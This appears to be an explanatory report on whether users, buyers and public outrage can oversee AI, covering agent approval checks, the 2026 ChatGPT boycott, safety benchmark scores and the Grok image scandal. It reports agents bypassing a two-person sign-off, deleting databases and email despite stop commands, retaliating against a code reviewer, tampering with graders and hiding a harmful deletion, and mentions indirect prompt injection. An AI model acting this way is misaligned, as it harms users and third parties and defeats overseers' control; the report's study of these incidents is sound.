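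The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested ones. They took 142 seconds over the whole day, or about eight seconds per action. Many of the unrequested actions they approved were the same phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed and many users would presumably welcome. They approved about a third of the other unrequested actions. They were far more vigilant than Anthropic's testers, but they had only 18 requests to get through, and unrequested actions came up often enough to keep them alert.

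An eight-second check costs about 7 cents at $30 an hour. If it catches 60% of mistakes, it saves 3 cents on the routine request in the worked example, so even a check this quick wouldn't pay for itself there.

Another 35 of Yan's participants set standing rules, which could spare them from deciding on every action. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. They also didn't reliably save time when Yan included the time spent setting the rules. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but the results give little reason to think that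 such rules make people more careful.

### Losses that fall on someone else

So far the user has borne the whole loss. Now suppose that an agent with access to someone's email has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending a friend's medical details to the wrong person, which would cost the friend $20,000. A 20-second check costs the user 17 cents and saves the friend an expected $2. The two of them together are much better off if the user checks, but a selfish user gains nothing from it. For the check to seem worthwhile, the user would have to give the friend's losses at least 8% of the weight they give their own. Most people surely do that for a friend, though perhaps not for a stranger whose address is in the inbox.

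When a user's request to an agent involves a friend, the friend has reason to check it but never sees it. Meta's Muse raises this problem on a large scale. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add information about their friends, family and contacts to the agent's memory, though these people may never have used the agent.

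*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly reported incidents, some of which involved harm of this kind. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. In another case, a volunteer rejected code that an agent had submitted to his project, and the agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Public reports can't show how common such cases are.

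It is also unclear whether people take more care when others could be harmed. Wu and colleagues' sample included 65 developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported more frequent approval without close review than other developers did. They may have had other safeguards later in the process, so this doesn't show that they were indifferent to the people at risk.

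Sometimes a third party harmed by an agent can make its user face consequences too. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who never approves individual actions while coding but reviews each one when the agent's work affects other teams. Colleagues can complain to him, and his employer can discipline him. An employer can also vet an agent before staff use it. But a stranger whose details are leaked by someone's personal AI assistant may not find out which assistant leaked them.

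### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic argues that more auto-approval doesn't mean less supervision, because what matters is being in a position to intervene. In its February study, people with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic thinks beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

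Loosely monitoring an agent takes less effort than making 100 separate decisions, and it leaves users more attention for the moments when something looks odd. Users may also not know what to forbid until they see the agent at work. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't specify a brand until they watched it choose one. In Wu and colleagues' study, 57% of the developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

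The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it appears, however. The Decoder, reporting on the study, noted that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%, the largest group, and that they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive in another 17%. People interrupt mostly to get better work out of the agent. This supervision is useful, but it may do little to prevent a harmful action that doesn't hold up the task.

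Interrupting an agent also works only if the user has time to do it. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, and another agent that kept deleting a user's email despite repeated commands to stop. For actions like these, the only useful human check is approval in advance. Most users would probably do best to let the agent do reversible work freely, watch it loosely, and have it ask before doing anything permanent. A user who got one request a day instead of 100 would have the time and a reason to read it.

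Better displays could make the remaining checks quicker. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned interface, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the sample was so small.

The companies have mostly chosen to automate the checking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, previously had to choose between approving actions frequently and giving it full access. Since April, a second AI agent has been able to approve or deny the riskier actions instead. Anthropic made a similar reviewer the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers caught 13.6%. The company still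 advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

A user with 100 requests a day has very good reason to rely on the reviewer if it works as well as the company says. But checking this is much harder than reading a prompt, and the result would help everyone who relies on the reviewer, so users again have an incentive to leave the checking to others.

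## The ChatGPT boycott of 2026 and whether buyers reward safer AI

Few users can test whether an AI product is as safe as its developer claims, but any of them can stop using it. If enough customers left careless companies for careful ones, developers would have a commercial reason to take care, even if no customer wrote to a legislator. This works only if customers can tell which products are safer and care enough to switch. In late February 2026, many Americans deleted ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's contract with the US military. The protest is good evidence that some customers will switch, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can tell which products are safer.

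### What buyers can and cannot judge

Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities. A buyer can check a search quality, such as the colour of a coat, before paying, but an experience quality, such as the taste of tinned tuna, becomes clear only in use. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which ordinary buyers cannot judge even after using the product. For example, a patient who feels well after having their appendix removed still doesn't know whether the operation was necessary. A credence good is a product whose quality is mostly of this kind.

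Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer reviewed the theory in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). A seller who knows more than the customer can provide too much or too little, or charge for work he didn't do. An AI developer that advertises careful testing and then skips some of it is like a mechanic who bills for a brake inspection he didn't do, because customers can't tell from using the product that the work was skipped.

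People can compare the prices of two chatbots before subscribing, and can tell within minutes how fluently each one writes. They seldom see the worst failures, because these are rare or hurt somebody else. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners won't notice that it also helps strangers write malware.

Suppose one assistant gives seriously harmful advice once in 10,000 conversations and a safer rival does so once in 100,000. Someone who has ten conversations a day, or about 3,650 a year, has a 69% chance of getting through the year without harmful advice from the first assistant and a 96% chance with the second. If they start out thinking they are equally likely to have either one, a year without harmful advice should raise their confidence that they have the safer one from 50% to only 58%. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 conversations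 without harmful advice, which would take about eight years. The developer would have replaced the model long before then. The calculation also assumes that they recognise harmful advice when they get it.

Some failures are easier to see, so safety isn't a credence quality in every respect. For example, a user will probably notice if an agent deletes their photographs.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI three years before ChatGPT existed, when all three worked at OpenAI. They started from the standard view that companies gain from making safe products if customers know how safe each product is and prefer the safer ones. They expected this incentive to be weak for AI because customers can't assess the risks of a complex model, just as they can't assess those of aviation software, and so can't adjust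 what they are willing to pay.

Askell and colleagues also pointed out that an unsafe product can hurt people who never bought it. Their example was a Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car.

Better information would not solve this second problem. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 per user per month and prevents $3 of expected harm, only 50 cents of which would have fallen on the user. A selfish, fully informed user would pay at most 50 cents more for the safeguard. The developer would therefore lose at least 50 cents per user each month by adding it, even though its benefits exceed its cost by $2.

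### The boycott in numbers

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on Friday 27 February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that "Cancel ChatGPT" spread on Reddit and X, where some users posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude.

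The most detailed early figures come from the app-analytics company Sensor Tower, whose analyst Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published them within days. (The Department of War is the current US government's name for the Department of Defense.)

| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's US uninstalls, Saturday 28 February | Up 295% | The day before |
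| ChatGPT's US uninstalls, daily average for 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% | The previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT's US downloads, 28 February | Down 13% | The day before |
| ChatGPT's US daily users | Down 2% | The week before |
| ChatGPT's global daily users, Monday 2 March | Up 3% | The day before |
| Claude's US downloads, 28 February | Up 51% | The day before |
| Claude's daily users, 2 March | Up 10% | The day before |

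Many news readers will have seen only the first of these numbers. It compares Saturday's deletions of the app with Friday's, so it doesn't measure the share of users who left. Suppose ChatGPT had 50 million US app users, and 50,000 of them, or 0.1%, deleted it on a normal day. A 295% rise would bring the day's total to 197,500, and the extra 147,500 deletions would be 0.3% of users. If uninstalls then ran at three times their normal level until 15 March, the extra deletions over those 16 days would total about 3% of users.

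The 50 million and the 0.1% are invented, since Lee gives only percentage changes. Lee contrasts the 295% with an average of 9% over the previous month, which is also a day-to-day change, not the share of users who delete ChatGPT on an ordinary day.

The large percentage increases in one-star reviews of ChatGPT started from a small number. The reviews rose by 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday, when there were just over 5,000. That implies there were only about 50 on the Friday.

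The number of people using ChatGPT is a better measure of the boycott's effect on OpenAI. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but they were only 2% lower than a week earlier, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. The global rise on Monday probably also reflects people going back to work. Lee reports a 17% fall in visits to ChatGPT's US website, but the dates given compare a Sunday with a Monday.

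ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times as large as Claude's, so its 3% rise on that Monday added roughly 18 times as many people as Claude's 10% rise.

Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store on the Saturday. The store's ranking mostly reflects recent downloads, so an app can top it with far fewer users than its rivals. Claude had also been climbing for weeks, from 124th on 28 January. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it had stayed in the top ten since Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT.

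Most of this is consistent with rational apathy. Deleting an app takes about a minute, which is worth 50 cents at $30 an hour, and a similar product was free. Many users probably also enjoyed making the gesture, or disliked using a product they now disapproved of. Subscribing to a rival cost them more. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday. But the new subscribers also got a useful product, so we can't count the whole payment as a sacrifice for the cause.

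### Whether the shift lasted

ChatGPT was already losing market share to its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had increased its share from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series of briefs from another app-analytics company, ChatGPT's share of US daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. Google's Gemini gained the most, helped by its place in Android and Google Search.

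Apptopia's April brief covers the month of the boycott, and Apptopia's May brief adds the month after it.

| Share of US daily users | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude | 1.5% | About 4% | 10% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT lost about three percentage points in February, about three more in March, the month of the boycott, and less than one in April. It might have done better in March without the protest, but the monthly figures show no sudden extra loss.

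Claude gained many more daily users than ChatGPT lost. The total number of daily users across these apps grew by 5% in March. For every 100 daily users in February, there were therefore 105 in March, with ChatGPT falling from 42 to between 40 and 41 and Claude rising from 4 to between 10 and 11. Most of Claude's growth must have come from new users, from people using more than one app, or from people who left ChatGPT and were replaced by others. ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8% in March.

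The two analytics companies disagree about whether Claude took users from ChatGPT. In its June brief, Apptopia put Claude's share at about 17% but concluded that Claude was "not stealing consumers" from ChatGPT on mobile phones. The proportion of ChatGPT users who also used Claude had risen from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May, and more than half of Claude's users also used ChatGPT. Sensor Tower (2026) found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at about 200% above average in the week of 9 to 15 March, and that many people who deleted the app appeared to switch to Claude.

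Both could be right, because ChatGPT has so many more users that a small loss for it would be a large gain for Claude. Based on the February shares, if 5% of ChatGPT's US daily users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by half.

The boycott probably brought Claude a lasting gain, since its share more than doubled in March and kept rising afterwards. But the news coverage also gave Claude publicity, and Anthropic had recently added a tool that lets people import what another chatbot has stored about them. Nobody can say how many of the new users came because of the contract and how many stayed because they liked the product. According to Apptopia's September brief, ChatGPT was still the most used chatbot app in the United States.

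### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published additions to its contract on 2 March, three days after reaching the agreement. The original terms, set out in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allowed the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that these terms did not clearly cover data that the government bought. Companies called data brokers sell records of where people go, which websites they visit and how they spend their money.

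Under the additions, the military shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

This was a real but limited concession on the point critics had raised. The contract remained in force, and the new text covered surveillance but did not change the terms on autonomous weapons. It forbids only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves room to argue about data collected incidentally. OpenAI says it can check compliance because it runs its own safety software and keeps security-cleared staff involved, but customers have no way to check. Axios reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

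We can't tell how much the boycott contributed to the concession, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also responding on X to critics of surveillance and explaining himself to his own employees. He told them that the company should not have rushed, and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported the renegotiation the next morning. The amendment came before anyone could know whether the lost users would return, so OpenAI may have been responding more to the threat of losing customers than to an actual loss.

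The protest worked much as fire-alarm oversight should. It takes some legal knowledge to see that a clause on "private information" may not cover data that anyone can buy, but the people deleting the app only needed to hear that someone they trusted had found the contract inadequate.

However, the alarm concerned something unusually visible. Journalists could report the contract, OpenAI had posted its wording, and a direct competitor had just turned down similar work. The protest did not follow any test that found ChatGPT more dangerous than Claude, and the people who switched learned nothing about how often either model fails. The company they chose, Anthropic, was still willing to serve the Pentagon within limits. A developer could reasonably conclude from the boycott that a public promise about who may use its models will win customers, but not that another month of safety testing would.

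### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether buyers would choose quality if they could see it, using a simulated market with 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents.

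Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which economists call lemons, only 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, a label showing each system's measured accuracy. The label was favourable for every good system, but also for a third of the lemons, which had done well on tests despite being trained on poor data. Another group, with nine lemons, got full disclosure. Its labels also showed the quality of the training data, so participants could be certain which system was good.

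The table compares what a label should be worth, based on these numbers, with what participants gained. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be correct about 55% of the time.

| Lemons among ten systems | Right answers from a random system | Right answers from a system with a favourable label | Average gain from partial disclosure, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36.4 coins |
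| 6 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 coins |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8.0 coins (not statistically significant) |

With three lemons, seven of the eight systems with a favourable label were good, so the label was reliable. With nine, only one in four was good, and people were better off ignoring the AI systems. The gain of 36.4 coins amounts to slightly more than one extra right answer in ten.

Partial disclosure helped people who used AI pick better systems, but it did not make people use AI more often. Even with full disclosure, participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, though they could see which system would be right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins of the roughly 810 they could have expected from delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident in their own judgement, liked being in control, or still distrusted the AI.

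Even an imperfect label steered people away from bad systems, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to label AI products. But quality was much easier to judge in the experiment than safety is. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, so accuracy was an experience quality. A wrong answer harmed only the person who chose the system, and no seller could change its prices or train a system to earn a better label. The experiment therefore can't show whether buyers would pay for protection against a failure they will probably never see, or one that would hurt a stranger.

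The group without labels got the same feedback for 30 rounds and still learned little about how common lemons were. They overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when lemons were common. This gives some reason for pessimism, because people will learn even less when they can't see their mistakes.

### What people say they would pay for

Researchers can also ask people to choose between imaginary products, a method known as conjoint analysis. Each product combines several features with a price, and from people's choices researchers estimate how large a price rise would cancel out the appeal of a feature. If a feature adds 0.4 points to an assistant's estimated appeal and each extra euro subtracts 0.2, the feature is worth €2 to the average respondent.

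Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert used this method in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022), asking more than 1,000 respondents in Germany to choose between personal AI assistants. The respondents valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small extra cost was enough to offset this preference. They hardly cared how much energy the assistant used.

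The study predates ChatGPT, and neither feature concerns safety in the sense of avoiding rare disasters. The difference between the two is still suggestive, because an explanation helps the buyer, while the damage from the assistant's energy use is spread over everybody. If people think about safety the same way, they may pay something to protect themselves and very little to protect others.

Respondents in conjoint studies also take it as given that a product has the features the researcher describes, which is a particularly serious weakness when the feature is safety. A survey could find that people would pay €5 a month for a safer chatbot, but that is what they would pay if they were sure it was safer. Real buyers have only the developer's word for it, and a sensible buyer should pay less for a promise they cannot check. Respondents also spend no real money, so they may overstate how much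 they care.

### Whether public scores can make safety visible

An independent score could let buyers look up a credence quality before paying. The security company Gray Swan began publishing such scores on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, with results from 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that grades their work.

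*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant run five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The person who gave the order would have seen only the extra space. Testers can find failures like this that customers miss.

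The gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on which risk is tested. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A buyer who wants the safest model has to decide which risks matter most, and few are equipped to do so.

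Reading the scores also has to be worth the buyer's time. Suppose one task in 100 gives an agent a tempting shortcut, and the agent then cheats at the rate Gray Swan measured. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a month, and loses $5 each time it cheats, would save about 62 cents a month by using the best model instead of the worst. If finding and understanding the scores takes ten minutes, and that time is worth $5 to them, they would need about eight months to recover it. A business that runs 10,000 tasks a month and loses $50 each time would save $3,100 a month. Businesses are therefore more likely to read the scores, at least for harms that fall on the buyer.

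Nobody has yet shown that the tracker changes what people buy, and it is too new for anyone to learn much from sales figures. The nearest evidence comes from other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led diners to choose cleaner restaurants, and that published ratings changed which health insurance plans people chose. They caution that most such evidence concerns products that are simpler to regulate. Diners also see restaurant grades at the door, whereas AI scores on a separate website will reach mainly people who are already interested.

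Tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. Public report cards on health care led some providers to avoid high-risk patients, which improved their scores without improving their care. AI developers could train a model to do well on a known test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to make this harder, but it has a conflict of interest. According to Faisal, it pays for its public tests itself under a written policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

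If every developer could publish a trustworthy safety score at no cost, outside testers might in theory be unnecessary. The safest developer would publish so that buyers didn't take it for average. Buyers would then think less of the developers that hadn't published, so the next safest would publish too, and so on until only the least safe stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. It requires buyers to notice which developers are silent and assume the worst of them, which is a lot to expect of people who have good reason not to study the subject. Developers can also publish only the tests on which they did well. Requiring every developer to disclose its results on the same tests would deal with both problems, provided that somebody checks the results.

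Buyers have less to evaluate when a product is certified. Airline passengers cannot judge aviation software either, but they don't have to compare aircraft failure rates, because a regulator bars unsafe aircraft from flying. An AI certificate could likewise reduce 17 benchmarks to a pass or a fail. It would hide the difference between a model that barely passed and one that did very well, so developers would have little commercial reason to exceed the standard. The certifier would have to set the standard high enough and protect non-customers as well as customers.

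Making sellers pay for bad outcomes may work better than informing buyers. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, compared several remedies in a laboratory market. Making sellers liable for inadequate service had a large effect, while letting buyers verify what they had received or letting sellers build a reputation had little. The sellers in that experiment could not escape liability, whereas the victim of an AI failure may have to prove which system caused the harm. Where victims can prove this, liability also covers people who never bought the product, whom even the best-informed customers have little selfish reason to protect.

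## The Grok image scandal and how long public outrage lasts

People can still get angry about harm to strangers. In late 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people, including children, in photographs. An international outcry followed, and by mid-January X said it had restricted Grok. Investigations and new laws take much longer. If the public loses interest before they are finished, the outcry will have a lasting effect only if someone continues the work without public attention.

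### Why attention rises and falls

Downs, who had explained why voters know so little, later wrote about why their concerns change so quickly. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) he described an issue-attention cycle, in which public alarm over a problem rises and then fades, often before anyone has solved it. Simonpoli (2023), in a study guide for politics students, sets out its five stages:

1. Pre-problem: the problem exists, but hardly anyone pays attention except the people it hurts.
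2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a striking event alarms the public, which is confident that society can put things right quickly.
3. Realising the cost: people discover that a real solution would require large sacrifices from many of them.
4. Gradual decline: some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the changes, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
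5. Post-problem: the issue stays in limbo, with occasional returns of interest.

Downs held that once a problem has been through the cycle, it almost always gets more attention and effort than it did before the alarm.

Three features make an issue prone to the cycle. Most people don't suffer from the problem, so nothing in their daily lives reminds them of it. The arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting enough to hold an audience for long, because many people consume news as entertainment.

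In the inequality p × B > C, the third feature means that C rises once a story stops being entertaining, while p and B stay the same. Someone can therefore rationally read about a scandal every day for a week and ignore the regulator's decision a year later.

AI harms differ a lot in how well they fit this description.

| Harm | Who suffers | Who gains | Drama | Likely course of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
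| Sexualised images of real people | A minority, mostly women and girls | The people who make them and perhaps the platform | High at first | A steep rise, then a decline |
| Chatbots that invent facts | Most users, now and then | Nobody much | Low | Modest but lasting |
| Unfair automated hiring | Some applicants, who seldom know | Employers who save money | Low | Mostly stuck in the first stage |
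| Skipped safety tests | Nobody, until something goes wrong | The developer | None before an accident | Stuck in the first stage |

### From the first images to the first restrictions

*Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, dates the first reports of the images to late 2025. Users needed only a photograph and a short instruction to make them. Some showed children undressed, in sexual positions or suffering physical harm. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. That figure leaves out the images of adults.

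Vergnolle also cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025. Even if each of the 23,000 images showed a different child, there was one such child for about every 3,600 users. The great majority of users therefore had no personal reason to keep thinking about the problem once news coverage declined.

X first put the responsibility on its users. At the start of January, it threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that new measures prevented people from using the Grok account to create intimate images of people.

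The outcry probably contributed to this change, but X was also under pressure from Ofcom, which could impose a heavy fine. The change was incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Grok was still making sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. Most of the public could not tell whether the new measures worked without trying to make such images themselves.

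### What the proceedings produced

By early December 2026, the scandal had led to a new European law, but neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had fined anyone over Grok.

| Proceeding | Position in late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's investigation of X | Open, and narrower since 14 October | No finding on Grok |
| European Commission's investigation of X and Grok | Undecided on 3 December | None |
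| EU ban on AI "nudification" tools | In application since 2 December | A rule |
| European Commission's earlier case against X | €120 million fine, which X is challenging in court | A fine, but for other breaches |

On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation. Ofcom could pursue the platform that spread the images, but not the company that had built the model. Two weeks later, it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok with Ofcom's own accounts and devices.

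The investigation found a fault that the public had missed. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, in certain circumstances, users who had not been verified as adults could still see pornography that X's age checks were supposed to hide. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it.

On 14 October, nine months into the case, Ofcom set aside the parts about protecting children from harmful content and concentrated on X's duties on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional notice. It must do that and hear X's response before it can find against the company. If it does find against X, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

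The Commission's case concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks they create. X had published three annual risk reports under the act, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the EU's earlier €120 million fine against X, partly for misleading blue checkmarks, followed a two-year investigation. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, with the support of the US Justice Department. If the Grok case also took two years, the Commission wouldn't decide it before 2028, and an appeal would take longer.

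The ban moved much faster. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that members proposed it in March. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on it on 7 May, and it has applied since 2 December. The speed owed a good deal to luck, because members could add the ban to a bill already in progress. *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (European Commission, 2026) shows that the Commission had proposed that bill, to simplify AI rules for businesses, only five months before the May agreement. This supports PauseAI's argument that campaigners must already have the means to use an opportunity when it arrives.

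The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers tools built to make such images and general tools sold without reasonable safety measures against them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). A purpose-built app is easy to recognise, but somebody has to test a chatbot to decide whether its safety measures are reasonable, and test it again whenever the developer changes it.

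It isn't clear that every EU country has somebody to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU after the ban began. A few days is too short to judge a law, but website owners evidently did not comply immediately.

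### How attention compares with the pace of the law

In February, Ofcom still acknowledged "significant public interest" in its investigation. In December, the start of the ban brought Grok back into the news. This resembles Downs's last stage, in which interest occasionally returns.

Even if public attention had declined slowly, most of it would have faded before the legal process finished. Suppose interest in the scandal halved every two months after Ofcom opened its case, which would be slow for a news story. It would have fallen to about 4% of its starting level by the October update and about 2.5% by the day the ban took effect. If the Commission reached a decision in January 2028, interest would be at 0.02%.

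Public attention to AI as a whole can return after a lull of several years. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles about AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015. Coverage then climbed to a peak in 2019, fell, and surged in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. These counts include product launches and business news, so they don't measure alarm.

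### A Dutch search for a moral panic

Some scholars expected ChatGPT to set off a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative public debate that exaggerates a threat. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for one in the Netherlands during 2023. They collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 11 Dutch news outlets between January and October, and used a language model to classify each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. They also surveyed a panel of adults repeatedly, with 1,212 usable respondents in the first round that asked about ChatGPT and 750 in the last. They used the outlets each person usually read to estimate how much of the coverage that person had seen.

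| Survey answers | Jan/Feb 2023 | Mar/Apr | Jul/Aug | Sep/Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Direction of the effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Dubèl and colleagues found no panic. News attention rose at first and then declined, and the share of negative sentences fell. People's expectations barely changed. The study reports a slight trend towards a more positive view, but the averages suggest this was mostly a recovery from a dip in the spring. In every round, the average respondent was slightly on the pessimistic side of the scale's midpoint of 4.

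People who saw more coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the model predicts that 54% of people with high exposure would hear of it by the next round, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. The measure of exposure is rough, since it relies on which outlets people said they usually read, so the study could have missed a small effect.

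This is some evidence against the fear that a public that reacts to alarms will panic over any new technology. Awareness also kept growing while coverage declined. That fits Downs's view that a problem keeps some of the attention it gains, although people were also hearing about ChatGPT at work and from friends.

One explanation Dubèl and colleagues offer is that a moral panic over ChatGPT had not happened yet. Earlier panics were mostly about children, who were probably not using ChatGPT much in 2023. The Grok scandal did involve children, and it provoked the outcry that ChatGPT had not. But that outcry was hardly a moral panic, because the abuse was real and much of it was plainly illegal.

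### Can outrage replace steady monitoring?

If public outrage works well enough, nobody needs to pay for regular inspections. The Grok case offers some support for this. X changed its product within days of Ofcom opening an investigation that has still not reached a decision. Public outrage was more useful than the existing regular monitoring, which had failed because X wrote its own risk reports and left Grok out of them.

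But the outrage came only after people had made thousands of images, and X's restrictions could not undo the harm to the people in them. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, or about one for every 30 to 40 million users. An inspector with access to the company could have found this warning sign before the scandal, but users could not, and a story about a small safety team would probably not have held their attention for long.

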